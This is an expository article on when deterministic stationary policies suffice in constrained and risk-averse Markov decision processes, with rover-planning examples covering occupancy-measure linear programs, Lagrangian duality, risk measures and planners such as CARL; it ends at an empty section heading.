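# Deterministic stationary policies in constrained and risk-averse Markov decision processes, and their use on robots

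## Markov decision processes, policies, constraints and risk measures

A rover that must drive to a goal on a limited supply of energy faces a standard problem in planning under uncertainty. Its wheels slip, so a command to go north sometimes takes it north-east, and a detour around rough ground uses energy that it may need for the rest of the trip. Roboticists often model such a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a cost for each action in each state. The solution is a policy, a rule for choosing an action based on what the rover has observed.

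The simplest kind of policy assigns one fixed action to each state. If the designer wants only a low expected cost, some policy of this kind is always good enough. But rover planners usually have other concerns too. According to *Energy-Constrained Navigation for Planetary Rovers under Hybrid RTG-Solar Power* (2025), a robot on a low-energy mission may run out of power early, or a conservative plan may keep it away from scientifically valuable ground. The designer therefore adds a budget, or penalises rare disasters more heavily than an average would, and one fixed action per state may then no longer be enough.

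Many roboticists would like to use deterministic stationary policies. In *Constrained Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes*, Ahmadi, Rosolia and colleagues (2020) compute such policies for a Mars rover and call them desirable because they are "more convenient to implement on actual robots". Whether such a policy is also the best depends on what the designer is minimising.

### The model and its costs

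An MDP has a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, a cost $c(s,a)$ and a distribution $\mu$ over starting states. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the rover got there. In the example of Ahmadi and colleagues, the states are the cells of a grid and the eight actions are moves to neighbouring cells. Each move uses 2 units of fuel, and hitting an obstacle has a cost of 10.

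There are two common ways to add up costs over a run. The discounted cost of a policy $\pi$ is

$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks later costs. The rover example uses $\gamma = 0.95$, so a collision fifty steps ahead counts for about 8% of a collision now. That is an odd way to treat a crash. The total cost drops the discount and simply sums until the run ends, and an MDP in which the agent must reach a goal at least total cost is a stochastic shortest path problem. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) sets up robot navigation this way, with the free cells of a known map as states, four moves, and a crash state that the robot cannot leave and that carries a fixed penalty.

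Without discounting, a policy that cycles among non-terminal states forever can accumulate infinite cost. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, rule this out by assuming that the MDP is transient, meaning that the expected number of visits to every non-terminal state is finite under every stationary policy. Their paper, like many others, maximises rewards. The formulas below use costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, so smaller values are better.

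### Two scales of policies

A policy can be deterministic or randomized, and either kind can depend on the current state alone or also on some or all of the earlier history.

| What the choice depends on | Deterministic | Randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary: current state only | In this cell, always go north | In this cell, go north with probability 0.7 and east with probability 0.3, at every visit |
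| Markov: current state and time step | Go north before step 20, east from then on | Go north with a probability that falls as the steps pass |
| History-dependent: everything observed so far | Go north if the trip has used less than 40 units of energy, east otherwise | Let the energy used so far set the probability of going north |

Each row includes the rows above it, because a policy need not use all the available information, and a deterministic policy is a randomised one that puts probability 1 on a single action. "Deterministic" describes how the policy chooses actions; the outcome of a run can still be random, for example because the robot's wheels slip. Another way to randomise is to draw a deterministic policy at random before the run starts and follow it to the end.

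Authors define "stationary" differently. A stationary policy may randomise in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), but in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) policies cannot randomise, so every stationary policy is deterministic.

How much memory a policy needs also depends on what the designer includes in the state. For a solar-powered rover near the lunar south pole, the light changes over time, and *Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions* (2024) stresses that both when and where the rover drives matter. A policy based only on the rover's map cell would work poorly there. A policy that also uses the time and the battery charge becomes stationary once both are part of the state. This augmented state holds the information that the policy would otherwise have to remember, but it gives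 the planner many more states to handle.

### Why the unconstrained problem has a deterministic stationary optimum

A 20-by-20 grid with eight moves has $8^{400}$ deterministic stationary policies, a finite number but hopeless to search one by one. The Bellman equation avoids the search. Write $V^*(s)$ for the lowest expected discounted cost from state $s$. Then

$$V^*(s) = \min_{a \in A} \Big\{ c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big\}.$$

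The expression in braces is the cost of acting now plus the discounted cost of acting optimally afterwards. Exactly one function solves the equation, because when two different guesses for $V^*$ are substituted into the right-hand side, the largest gap between the results is at most $\gamma$ times the largest gap between the guesses. Repeated substitution therefore converges to the same limit from every guess.

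Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that takes, in each state, an action that attains the minimum. Grand-Clément proves that no policy does better. Suppose another policy, with any amount of memory and randomness, has reached state $s$. It picks each action with some probability, so its expected value for the expression in braces is an average of the values for the single actions. This average is at least the smallest of those values, which is $V^*(s)$.

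Applying this inequality at steps 0 through $H$ shows that the rival policy's expected cost over those steps, plus $\gamma^{H+1}$ times the expected $V^*$ of the state it then reaches, is at least $V^*(s_0)$. Costs are bounded, so the $\gamma^{H+1}$ term vanishes as $H$ grows, and the rival policy's total expected cost is at least $V^*(s_0)$. For $\pi^*$, each of these inequalities is an equality, so $\pi^*$ is optimal from every starting state.

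The proof uses two facts. The expected cost is linear in the action probabilities, so randomizing between actions has no advantage. The remaining problem is also the same at every visit to a state, so the best action need not depend on the time or the history. If the rover has a deadline, the second fact no longer holds, because the remaining problem depends on the time left. With three steps left, a short, risky path may be the only one worth trying. The optimal policy is then deterministic and Markov, but generally not stationary. For undiscounted total cost in a transient MDP, some deterministic stationary policy is again optimal, as Su and colleagues recall.

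The theorem guarantees at least one optimal policy of this kind. If two actions tie for the minimum, any random choice between them is also optimal.

### Budgets and occupancy measures

A constrained MDP (CMDP) keeps one cost to minimise and adds others that must stay within budgets. With further costs $d_1,\dots,d_n$ and budgets $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_n$, the problem is

$$\min_{\pi} J_c(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{d_i}(\pi) \le \beta_i, \quad i = 1,\dots,n.$$

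For the rover, $c$ might charge for collisions and $d_1$ for energy.

The budget in this definition limits the average over runs. Suppose a policy uses 50 units of energy in half of its runs and 150 in the other half. It meets an average budget of 100, but with a 120-unit battery it would strand the rover in half of its runs. A battery imposes a hard constraint because its charge must stay positive in every run. *Stochastic Shortest Path with Energy Constraints in POMDPs* (2016) treats energy this way, and *Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar Permanently Shadowed Regions* (2023) likewise plans for a rover to reach a safe place with enough charge left. An average budget is better suited to a resource that a fleet shares, or one that evens out over many trips, than to a single rover's battery.

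The standard tool for CMDPs is the occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes each action in each state:

$$x_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{P}^{\pi}(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

Some authors multiply it by $1-\gamma$ so that it sums to 1. Every expected cost is a weighted sum of its entries,

$$J_c(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} x_\pi(s,a)\, c(s,a),$$

and the same holds for each $d_i$. The objective and the budgets are therefore all linear in $x$. The possible occupancy measures are the non-negative solutions of a set of balance equations, one per state, which say that the visits to a state equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals:

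$$\sum_a x(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x(s,a).$$

A CMDP is thus a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

A solution $x$ defines a policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a) / \sum_b x(s,b)$, or any action if $s$ has no visits. This policy is stationary, and it reproduces $x$ exactly because its own visit counts satisfy the same balance equations, which have only one solution once the policy is fixed. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* concludes that for every history-dependent policy, some stationary policy has the same expected discounted costs, provided that all costs share one discount factor. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* shows that stationary policies are optimal even for countably many states and actions. For runs of fixed length, *Compositional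 Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) counts the visits separately for each time step, and the same division then gives a Markov policy.

An average budget therefore does not require a policy with memory, but it can require a randomized one, since the division above often leaves two actions with positive probability in one state.

### Four ways to score a risky cost

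Expected cost does not reflect how much the cost varies. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give the example of choosing between a 5% chance of winning 1000 and a sure 50, which have the same average, though most people take the sure 50. For the rover, compare a safe route that always uses 14 units of energy with a gamble $X$ that uses 10 units with probability 0.9 and 50 with probability 0.1. Both average 14. A risk measure replaces the average with a number that is sensitive to the bad runs.

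Value at risk (VaR) is a quantile, the smallest threshold that the cost exceeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon(X) = \min\{z : \mathbb{P}(X \le z) \ge 1-\varepsilon\}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the gamble has a VaR of 10, below the safe route's 14. VaR at this level ignores the worst 20% of cases, and the high-cost outcome has only a 10% chance, so even a cost of 5000 would not change the VaR.

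Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the cost over that worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of outcomes. In the form that Ahmadi, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Averse Stochastic Shortest Path Planning*, use,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(X) = \min_{\zeta} \Big\{ \zeta + \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(X-\zeta)_+\big] \Big\},$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative numbers by zero. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ half of the worst fifth costs 50 and the other half 10, which makes 30. A level near 1 is close to risk-neutral, since CVaR at level 1 is the plain average, and a level near 0 is very averse and approaches the worst case. Other texts quote the complement, and their "95% CVaR" is $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}$ in this notation.

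The entropic risk measure (ERM) averages exponentials of the cost:

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\theta(X) = \tfrac{1}{\theta} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta X}\big], \qquad \theta > 0.$$

Its parameter has the opposite effect, with small $\theta$ giving nearly the average and large $\theta$ nearly the worst case. For small $\theta$, the measure is roughly the mean plus $\theta/2$ times the variance. The gamble's value is 14.8 at $\theta = 0.01$ and 28.5 at $\theta = 0.1$. However, a $\theta$ of 0.1 is hard to interpret, and the ranking of routes can change if an engineer switches from watt-hours to joules without rescaling $\theta$.

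Entropic value at risk (EVaR) removes that awkwardness by optimising over $\theta$ at a fixed level $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\varepsilon(X) = \inf_{\theta > 0} \Big\{ \mathrm{ERM}_\theta(X) + \tfrac{1}{\theta} \log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon} \Big\}.$$

The formula comes from the Chernoff inequality, $\mathbb{P}(X \ge z) \le e^{-\theta z}\, \mathbb{E}[e^{\theta X}]$. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $z$ gives a bound for each $\theta$, and the formula uses the $\theta$ that makes this bound tightest. *Entropic Value-at-Risk* (Ahmadi-Javid, 2012) introduced the measure as the tightest bound on both VaR and CVaR that can be obtained from the Chernoff inequality. For the gamble at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the best $\theta$ is about 0.1 and the score is 28.5 + 16.1 = 44.6, which is closer to the worst case of 50 than to the CVaR of 30.

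CVaR and EVaR are coherent, meaning they meet four conditions. If one cost is never lower than another, its score is no lower; adding a constant to the cost adds the same constant to the score; doubling the cost doubles the score; and the score of a weighted average of two costs is at most the same weighted average of their scores. ERM fails the doubling condition. VaR fails the averaging condition. For example, at $\varepsilon = 0.15$ one gamble has a VaR of 10, but the sum of two independent copies has a VaR of 60, so their average has a VaR of 30. Each copy has a 10% chance of going wrong, which is below $\varepsilon$, but the chance that at least one goes wrong is 19%.

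### Static and nested risk

A run has many steps, so the designer must also decide where to apply the risk measure $\rho$. A static risk measure scores the total cost of the run once. A nested one scores afresh at every step the cost still to come:

$$\text{static: } \rho\Big(\sum_t c_t\Big), \qquad \text{nested: } \rho\big(c_0 + \rho(c_1 + \rho(c_2 + \cdots))\big).$$

Each inner $\rho$ in the nested form is conditional on what the rover has observed by then. The two forms give the same value for expected cost but can give very different values for CVaR, even when the total cost has the same distribution.

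Suppose the gamble above unfolds in two stages. The rover enters loose sand with probability 0.2, and once there it bogs down with probability 0.5. The cost is 50 if it bogs down and 10 otherwise. The overall probability of a cost of 50 is still 0.1, so the static CVaR at level 0.2 is still 30. The nested CVaR is calculated backwards from the second stage. In the sand, costs of 50 and 10 are equally likely, so the worst fifth of outcomes all have a cost of 50, and the CVaR there is 50. At the start, the rover has a 0.2 chance of entering the sand, which accounts for the entire worst fifth of outcomes, so the nested CVaR is also 50.

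Grand-Clément describes this as a failure of law invariance, meaning that the nested score can depend on when costs or information arrive as well as on the distribution of the total cost. Under fairly general assumptions, only the entropic risk measure, including its two limits, the average and the worst case, avoids this problem. It gives the two-stage gamble 28.5 at $\theta = 0.1$ either way. Nesting still has a large practical advantage because it restores a Bellman equation in the original states. Static CVaR generally has no such equation, so the best action can depend on how much cost the rover has already accumulated.

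## Why a limit on expected cost can make randomising optimal

A designer can meet a limit on expected cost by choosing at random between two plans, one that exceeds the limit and one that stays well below it. Sometimes this performs far better on the objective than any single plan that meets the limit, and the best policy then has to randomise.

*Finding Optimal Deterministic Policies for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Schmalz and Trevizan, 2024) gives an example in which an agent must travel from A to B and can go slow, medium or fast. Each speed uses a fixed amount of money, fuel and time, so only the policy can make the outcome random. The agent wants to spend as little money as possible while keeping expected fuel and expected time at 5 or less.

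| Speed | Money | Fuel | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Medium | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fast | 5 | 9 | 2 |

Slow takes too long and fast burns too much fuel. Medium is the only speed that meets both limits, and it costs 7. Now suppose the agent goes slow with probability 0.6 and fast with probability 0.4. Its expected costs are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{money:}\quad & 0.6 \cdot 1 + 0.4 \cdot 5 = 2.6,\\
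\text{fuel:}\quad & 0.6 \cdot 1 + 0.4 \cdot 9 = 4.2,\\
\text{time:}\quad & 0.6 \cdot 7 + 0.4 \cdot 2 = 5.
\end{aligned}$$

The coin toss meets both limits on average and saves more than 60% of the money, but no single trip meets both. Schmalz and Trevizan remark that medium would be preferable in many practical applications, despite its price.

Without limits, a planner could simply replace the coin toss with its cheaper side. Here that side is slow, which breaks the time limit.

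### The linear program over occupancy measures

In a problem with many states, the planner has to decide where to randomise and with what probabilities. The linear program over occupancy measures settles both questions. With $K$ budgets and discounted costs, the full program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{x}\quad & \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,x(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a x(s',a) - \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a) = \mu(s') \quad \text{for every state } s',\\
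& \sum_{s,a} d_i(s,a)\,x(s,a) \le \beta_i, \quad i = 1,\dots,K,\\
& x(s,a) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.
\end{aligned}$$

There is one unknown for each state-action pair, one balance equation for each state, and one inequality for each budget. As before, dividing each $x(s,a)$ by the total for its state gives the policy's action probabilities.

In a stochastic shortest path problem, $\gamma$ is 1 and the goal states have no outgoing actions. Schmalz and Trevizan describe it as a network of pipes. One unit of flow enters at the start, divides among the actions there, then among each action's possible next states, and so on until it drains out at the goals. The flow through the pipe for action $a$ in state $s$ is $x(s,a)$, which can exceed 1 if the agent returns to $s$ repeatedly.

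The three-speed example has one decision state and no way back to it, so the flows are simply probabilities:

$$\begin{aligned}
\min\quad & x_{\text{slow}} + 7x_{\text{med}} + 5x_{\text{fast}}\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_{\text{slow}} + x_{\text{med}} + x_{\text{fast}} = 1,\\
& x_{\text{slow}} + 5x_{\text{med}} + 9x_{\text{fast}} \le 5,\\
& 7x_{\text{slow}} + 4x_{\text{med}} + 2x_{\text{fast}} \le 5,
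\end{aligned}$$

with all three unknowns non-negative. The solution is $(0.6,\, 0,\, 0.4)$.

Planners for unconstrained problems usually compute value functions rather than occupancy measures. In *Heuristic Search in Dual Space for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Trevizan, Thiébaux and colleagues (2016) explain why this works badly with cost constraints. The planner would need a separate value function for each cost, all for the same policy. The Bellman equations would then multiply unknown action probabilities by unknown values, which makes the problem non-convex and very hard to solve. With occupancy measures, a single $x$ gives every expected cost, and an extra budget adds only one linear inequality.

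### How much randomness the budgets can require

A rover on a 20-by-20 grid with one limit on its expected energy use needs to randomise its choice of action in at most one cell. This follows from counting the constraints at a vertex of the linear program.

The feasible points of the program form a polytope, a solid with flat faces in many dimensions, and a linear objective reaches its minimum at some corner. Adding an unknown to each budget constraint for the unused part of the budget turns the inequality into an equation, which gives $|S| + K$ equations in total. At a corner, the number of positive unknowns cannot exceed the number of equations that involve them. If it did, those unknowns could shift slightly in either direction along some line without violating any equation, so the point would not be a corner.

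Suppose the policy visits $m$ states. Every term in the balance equation of an unvisited state is zero, so that equation does not restrict the positive unknowns. This leaves $m + K$ equations and therefore at most $m + K$ positive unknowns. Each visited state has at least one action with positive flow, which accounts for $m$ of these unknowns and leaves at most $K$ for extra actions. The extra actions may all belong to one state, where the policy then randomises among $K+1$ actions, or be spread over as many as $K$ states with two actions each.

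A limit with room to spare also adds no extra action, because its unused part counts as one of the positive unknowns. In the three-speed example, the time limit is tight and the fuel limit has 0.8 to spare, so the solution has only one extra action despite the two limits. With no limits, the count gives exactly one action per visited state, which is the usual deterministic optimum.

Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained discounted dynamic programming*, proved the bound for discounted costs, including for countably many states. For costs averaged over an infinite run, the result dates from Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, who treated a single limit. They first constructed an optimal policy that chooses randomly between two deterministic policies at every step, with fixed probabilities. In a note added in proof, they reported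 that randomising in one state is enough. Ross (1989), in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, extended the bound to $K$ limits, and *Ergodic control of Markov chains with constraints* (1994) extended it to countable state spaces.

Ross assumes that the MDP is unichain, so each deterministic stationary policy leads the system into a single group of recurring states, wherever it starts. Without that assumption, the system may end up in any one of several groups under the same policy and stay there, and the long-run average depends on which one. *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* finds that in this general case an optimal policy may have to change over time as well as randomise.

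The bound limits the number of extra actions, but a stationary policy may still randomise at every visit to a state, indefinitely. Feinberg and Shwartz show that for discounted costs there is also an optimal policy that randomises only during a finite initial period and is deterministic and stationary afterwards. This policy is not stationary overall, so using it requires keeping track of time.

A clock or counter can sometimes replace randomisation. When there is a single limit on a long-run average, Ross proves that a round-robin policy, which rotates among choices in a fixed pattern, is optimal. If the agent in the three-speed example repeats its trip forever, it can make three slow trips and two fast ones in every five. Its average costs are then exactly 2.6, 4.2 and 5.

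### Prices that identify the actions but not their proportions

Another way to handle a budget is to put a price on the constrained cost and add it to the objective. For prices $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K \ge 0$, the Lagrange multipliers, define

$$L(\lambda) = \min_{\pi} \Big\{ J_c(\pi) + \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lambda_i \big( J_{d_i}(\pi) - \beta_i \big) \Big\}.$$

For each constraint, the Lagrangian adds $\lambda_i$ times the expected use minus the budget, so exceeding a budget raises the objective and staying below it lowers the objective. With the multipliers $\lambda_i$ fixed, minimising the Lagrangian is an ordinary MDP with cost $c + \sum_i \lambda_i d_i$, so some deterministic stationary policy attains the minimum.

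$L(\lambda)$ never exceeds the cost of the best feasible policy, because every term in the sum is zero or negative for a feasible policy. The dual problem is to find the $\lambda$ that maximises $L(\lambda)$. By the duality theorem of linear programming, this maximum equals the optimal cost of the constrained problem if policies may randomise.

In the three-speed example, let $\lambda_F$ be the price of fuel and $\lambda_T$ the price of time. The three terms below are for slow, medium and fast:

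$$L(\lambda_F,\lambda_T) = \min\{\, 1 - 4\lambda_F + 2\lambda_T,\;\; 7 - \lambda_T,\;\; 5 + 4\lambda_F - 3\lambda_T \,\}.$$

Set $\lambda_F = 0$ and $\lambda_T = 0.8$. Before the time allowance is subtracted, slow gives $1 + 0.8 \cdot 7 = 6.6$, fast gives $5 + 0.8 \cdot 2 = 6.6$, and medium gives 10.2. Subtracting $0.8 \cdot 5 = 4$ for the allowance from the smallest of these gives $L = 2.6$. No other nonnegative values of $\lambda_F$ and $\lambda_T$ give a larger $L$. For any such values, the average of the slow and fast terms with weights 0.6 and 0.4 is $2.6 - 0.8\lambda_F$, and the minimum of the three terms cannot exceed this average.

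These Lagrange multipliers are correct, and the dual value of 2.6 equals the cost of the best policy. But a planner that solves the MDP with them finds a tie between slow and fast. Always choosing slow breaks the time limit because it takes 7 units of time, and always choosing fast breaks the fuel limit because it burns 9 units of fuel. The best policy chooses slow with probability $p$, and the time limit requires $7p + 2(1-p) = 5$, so $p = 0.6$.

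Changing the prices slightly does not make medium the selected policy. If fuel stays free, any time price below 0.8 selects slow and any price above it selects fast. Medium is selected alone only at much higher prices, such as 5.75 for fuel and 10 for time, where $L$ has fallen to $-3$. If medium took 5 units of time instead of 4, it would still be feasible, but no prices would select it. The 60–40 mix would use the same time and less money and fuel, so at least one of slow and fast would be cheaper than medium at any prices.

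The best deterministic policy has a cost of 7, which is 4.4 above the dual value of 2.6. Closing this gap requires searching over deterministic policies, which is an NP-complete problem.

When randomisation is allowed, every deterministic policy in an optimal mix $\pi^*$ must minimise the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers $\lambda^*$. Schmalz and Trevizan (2025) prove this in *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation*. Since $\pi^*$ is feasible, its Lagrangian value is at most its ordinary cost $J_c(\pi^*)$. By duality, $J_c(\pi^*)$ equals $L(\lambda^*)$, the lowest Lagrangian value of any policy, so $\pi^*$ attains this minimum. The Lagrangian value of $\pi^*$ is also an average over its deterministic policies, and an average can equal the minimum only if every policy in it does. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) reaches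 the same conclusion for chance-constrained control, where the limit applies to a probability.

The tie at the correct Lagrange multipliers is typical. The function $L$ is the minimum of finitely many linear functions, one for each deterministic stationary policy, so its graph is a concave surface made of flat pieces. Its highest point often lies where pieces meet, so two or more policies tie there.

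Beutler and Ross construct an optimal policy for a single limit by weighting the constrained cost with a Lagrange multiplier. As the multiplier increases from zero, the constrained cost of the best policy never rises, and because there are finitely many deterministic policies, it falls in jumps. If some multiplier brings the cost exactly to the limit, a deterministic policy is optimal. If the cost jumps past the limit, two policies tie at the multiplier where the jump occurs, one with a cost above the limit and one below it. Choosing between them with a biased coin at every step gives a long-run cost that varies continuously with the bias, so some bias meets the limit exactly.

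The jump also causes trouble for primal-dual methods, which alternately adjust the policy and the Lagrange multipliers. Suppose the agent in the three-speed example keeps the fuel multiplier at zero. In each round it picks the speed with the lowest penalised cost, then changes the time multiplier in proportion to the overrun. Slow exceeds the time limit by 2, so the multiplier rises. Once it passes 0.8, the agent switches to fast, which is 3 below the limit, and the multiplier falls again. The rises and falls balance only if the agent goes slow in 60% of the rounds. The average over many rounds therefore approaches the optimal mix, but the policy in any single round breaks a limit.

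Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, show such oscillations for an existing primal-dual method on a problem with two actions. Their remedy is to add a small bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. Each set of prices then has exactly one best policy, and that policy randomises. In the three-speed example, with a weight of 0.1 on entropy and a time price of about 0.792, it goes slow with probability 0.6 and fast with probability 0.4. Lu and colleagues prove that their method's final policy comes close to the constrained optimum, which removes the need to average over earlier rounds.

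### Tossing the coin during the run or before it

An agent can randomise its action each time it visits a state, or it can pick a deterministic policy at random before the run and follow it to the end. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) calls the second kind "mixing policies". In the three-speed example the two methods are equivalent, because the agent decides only once. When a run can return to the same state, the two methods can still give the same expected costs, but they usually need different randomisation probabilities to do so.

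A rover at the foot of a sandy slope can either climb, which succeeds half of the time and otherwise returns it to the foot, or take a detour, which always works. If it chooses by tossing a fair coin at every visit to the foot, it gets past the slope with probability $0.5 \cdot 0.5 + 0.5 \cdot 1 = 0.75$ per visit. It therefore visits the foot $1/0.75 = 4/3$ times on average, with an average of 2/3 climb attempts and 2/3 detours.

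The rover could instead draw its policy once, before it sets out. Always climbing takes two attempts on average, and always detouring takes one. A fair draw would therefore give an average of one climb and half a detour, which differs from the coin's averages. To match them, the rover must choose the climbing policy with probability 1/3 and the detour policy with probability 2/3, which gives an average of $1/3 \cdot 2 = 2/3$ of a climb and 2/3 of a detour.

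Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2008), in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, give the general conversion for discounted costs. If a stationary policy randomises in state $s$, the probability of drawing the version that always takes action $a$ there is

$$w(a) = \frac{x(s,a)}{N_a(s)},$$

where $x$ is the occupancy measure of the original policy and $N_a(s)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $s$ when the policy always takes $a$ there. For the climb this is $(2/3)/2 = 1/3$. An action that brings the rover back more often gets a smaller weight, because one draw of it leads to more uses. The same calculation works for the undiscounted slope because the rover always leaves in the end. Beutler and Ross give a similar warning for long-run averages, where it is tempting to average the costs of two policies using the bias of the coin.

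Two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected costs, so either both meet a budget on average cost or both exceed it, but their individual runs can still differ. If a coin is tossed each time the robot reaches the foot of the slope, one run in eight starts with a failed climb followed by a detour. This never happens if the choice is drawn once in advance. The chance of three or more climbs is about 3% with the coin and 8% with the advance draw. A risk measure applied to the total cost can therefore differ between the two policies.

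The conversion also has a geometric explanation. Denardo and colleagues note that, without budgets, the corners of the set of occupancy measures are exactly those of the deterministic stationary policies, so every occupancy measure is a weighted average of these corners. Budgets cut off part of the set and can create new corners between the old ones. An optimum under $K$ budgets is a mix of at most $K+1$ deterministic stationary policies, and Denardo and colleagues prove that these policies can be ordered so that each differs from the next in only one state. For the rover with a single energy budget, the optimum mixes at most two complete plans, which differ in only one cell.

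Even fewer policies are needed when the limits depend on each other. In *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage*, Sun and Pappas (2026) schedule transmissions from $K$ sensors, with a limit on each sensor's transmission rate and another on the total rate. These $K+1$ limits would normally allow a mix of $K+2$ policies. But the total rate is the sum of the individual rates, and Sun and Pappas show that $K+1$ components are therefore enough. Each component specifies a deterministic policy and the group of states in which it keeps running, because a scheduler may never update some source, and its long-run cost then depends on the starting state.

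Lu and colleagues object to drawing a policy in advance for two reasons. The first is that a primal-dual method that averages over its rounds has to store the policy from every round. That problem comes from the method, since the optimum itself needs only $K+1$ policies. The second objection, which still stands, is that the limits hold only on average over the draw, and the policy the robot receives may violate them badly. In a version of the three-speed example with many trips, a rover that draws "always slow" would be late on every trip.

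### Planners that build the optimum from deterministic policies

The linear program has an unknown for every action in every reachable state, so large problems take a lot of computation. Trevizan and colleagues' planner, i-dual, starts with a small program around the initial state and adds states only when the current best policy reaches them. It uses lower bounds on the remaining costs to avoid unpromising states, but it still solves a series of increasingly large linear programs.

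CARL, which Schmalz and Trevizan introduced in their 2025 paper, works mainly with prices. It has three steps.

1. It searches for the prices that maximise $L$. At each set of prices it solves an ordinary shortest path problem with a fast heuristic search and keeps track of every cost separately. The amount by which the resulting policy exceeds or undershoots each limit gives the slope of $L$, and hence the direction in which to change that price.
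2. At the best prices it collects every action that belongs to some optimal policy. Ordinary planners can stop once they have found one such policy, so CARL needs a stricter stopping rule that makes the values accurate for all tied policies.
3. It solves a set of linear equations and inequalities that divide the flow among the tied actions. Limits with a positive price must hold exactly, and the others must not be exceeded.

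In the three-speed example, the last step is the equation $7p + 2(1-p) = 5$.

The last step can be necessary even when all the prices are zero. In another example from the same paper, a commuter wants to get to work as fast as possible by running, taking a taxi, or walking to an unreliable train. Expected spending must be at most 15 and expected effort at most 10. Running and taking a taxi are equally fast, but neither meets both limits. The unique optimum chooses each with probability 0.5. The commuter then arrives as quickly as if there were no limits, which no deterministic policy can achieve while meeting both limits.

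CARL normally adjusts one Lagrange multiplier at a time, which is quick but can get stuck. Schmalz and Trevizan construct a problem with two limits where $L$ is 1 when both multipliers are zero and falls if either rises alone, but reaches 10 when both rise to 2. CARL can detect such a failure, because the policy it extracts then has an expected cost above $L$, and it switches to a slower method that is guaranteed to converge.

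CARL solved 1,264 of 1,290 benchmark problems, with 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory for each, while the best earlier planners solved 808. It needed to solve only 6.7 shortest path problems on average. In one setting of a search-and-rescue task, where a drone must find a survivor quickly on limited expected fuel, CARL solved all 30 instances and no earlier planner solved more than 9. However, i-dual did better than CARL on problems with a single lift, and another linear-programming planner was faster at scheduling a printer with unreliable parts when the limit on failures was tight. CARL's estimates of the remaining cost did not account for the limits, so they gave poor guidance there.

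Some tasks require memory as well as randomisation. In *How hard is it to solve constrained sc-LTL planning problems?*, Xuan and Wang (2025) study a robot that must maximise its probability of completing one task while completing another with at least a given probability. They specify both tasks in co-safe linear temporal logic, a formal language for instructions such as "visit A, then B" that a finite run can fulfil. The robot has to remember which parts of the tasks it has already done.

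In one example, a robot has two equally likely starting points. The aim is to maximise its probability of reaching a goal while keeping its probability of visiting a checkpoint at 0.9 or more. From the first starting point, the robot can do both by trying for the checkpoint until it gets there and then heading for the goal. This requires memory but no randomisation. From the second, it can reach only one of the two, and the best policy heads for the goal with probability 0.2 and the checkpoint with probability 0.8. Overall, the robot reaches the checkpoint with probability 0.9 and the goal with probability 0.6. A deterministic policy would always have to choose the checkpoint from the second starting point, so it would reach the goal with probability at most 0.5.

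Xuan and Wang add progress on both tasks to the state, which makes a stationary policy sufficient. They construct an optimal policy in which the robot, after completing one task, follows a deterministic policy that maximises the probability of completing the other. The linear program only has to cover the period before the robot completes its first task. It counts the highest achievable probability of completing the remaining task as a reward when the first is completed.

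The method was tested on a 4-by-5 grid with traps, where moves in the risky cells slip sideways with probability 0.2. The robot had to visit A and then B, and to reach C with at least a required probability. The computed policy randomised in a single cell, as the counting bound would suggest for one limit. As the required probability rose from about 0.21, only the action probabilities in that cell changed, and the robot kept the same action in every other cell it visited. Below 0.21 the unconstrained deterministic policy already met the limit, and above 0.64 no policy could.

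## Constrained problems that still have a deterministic optimum

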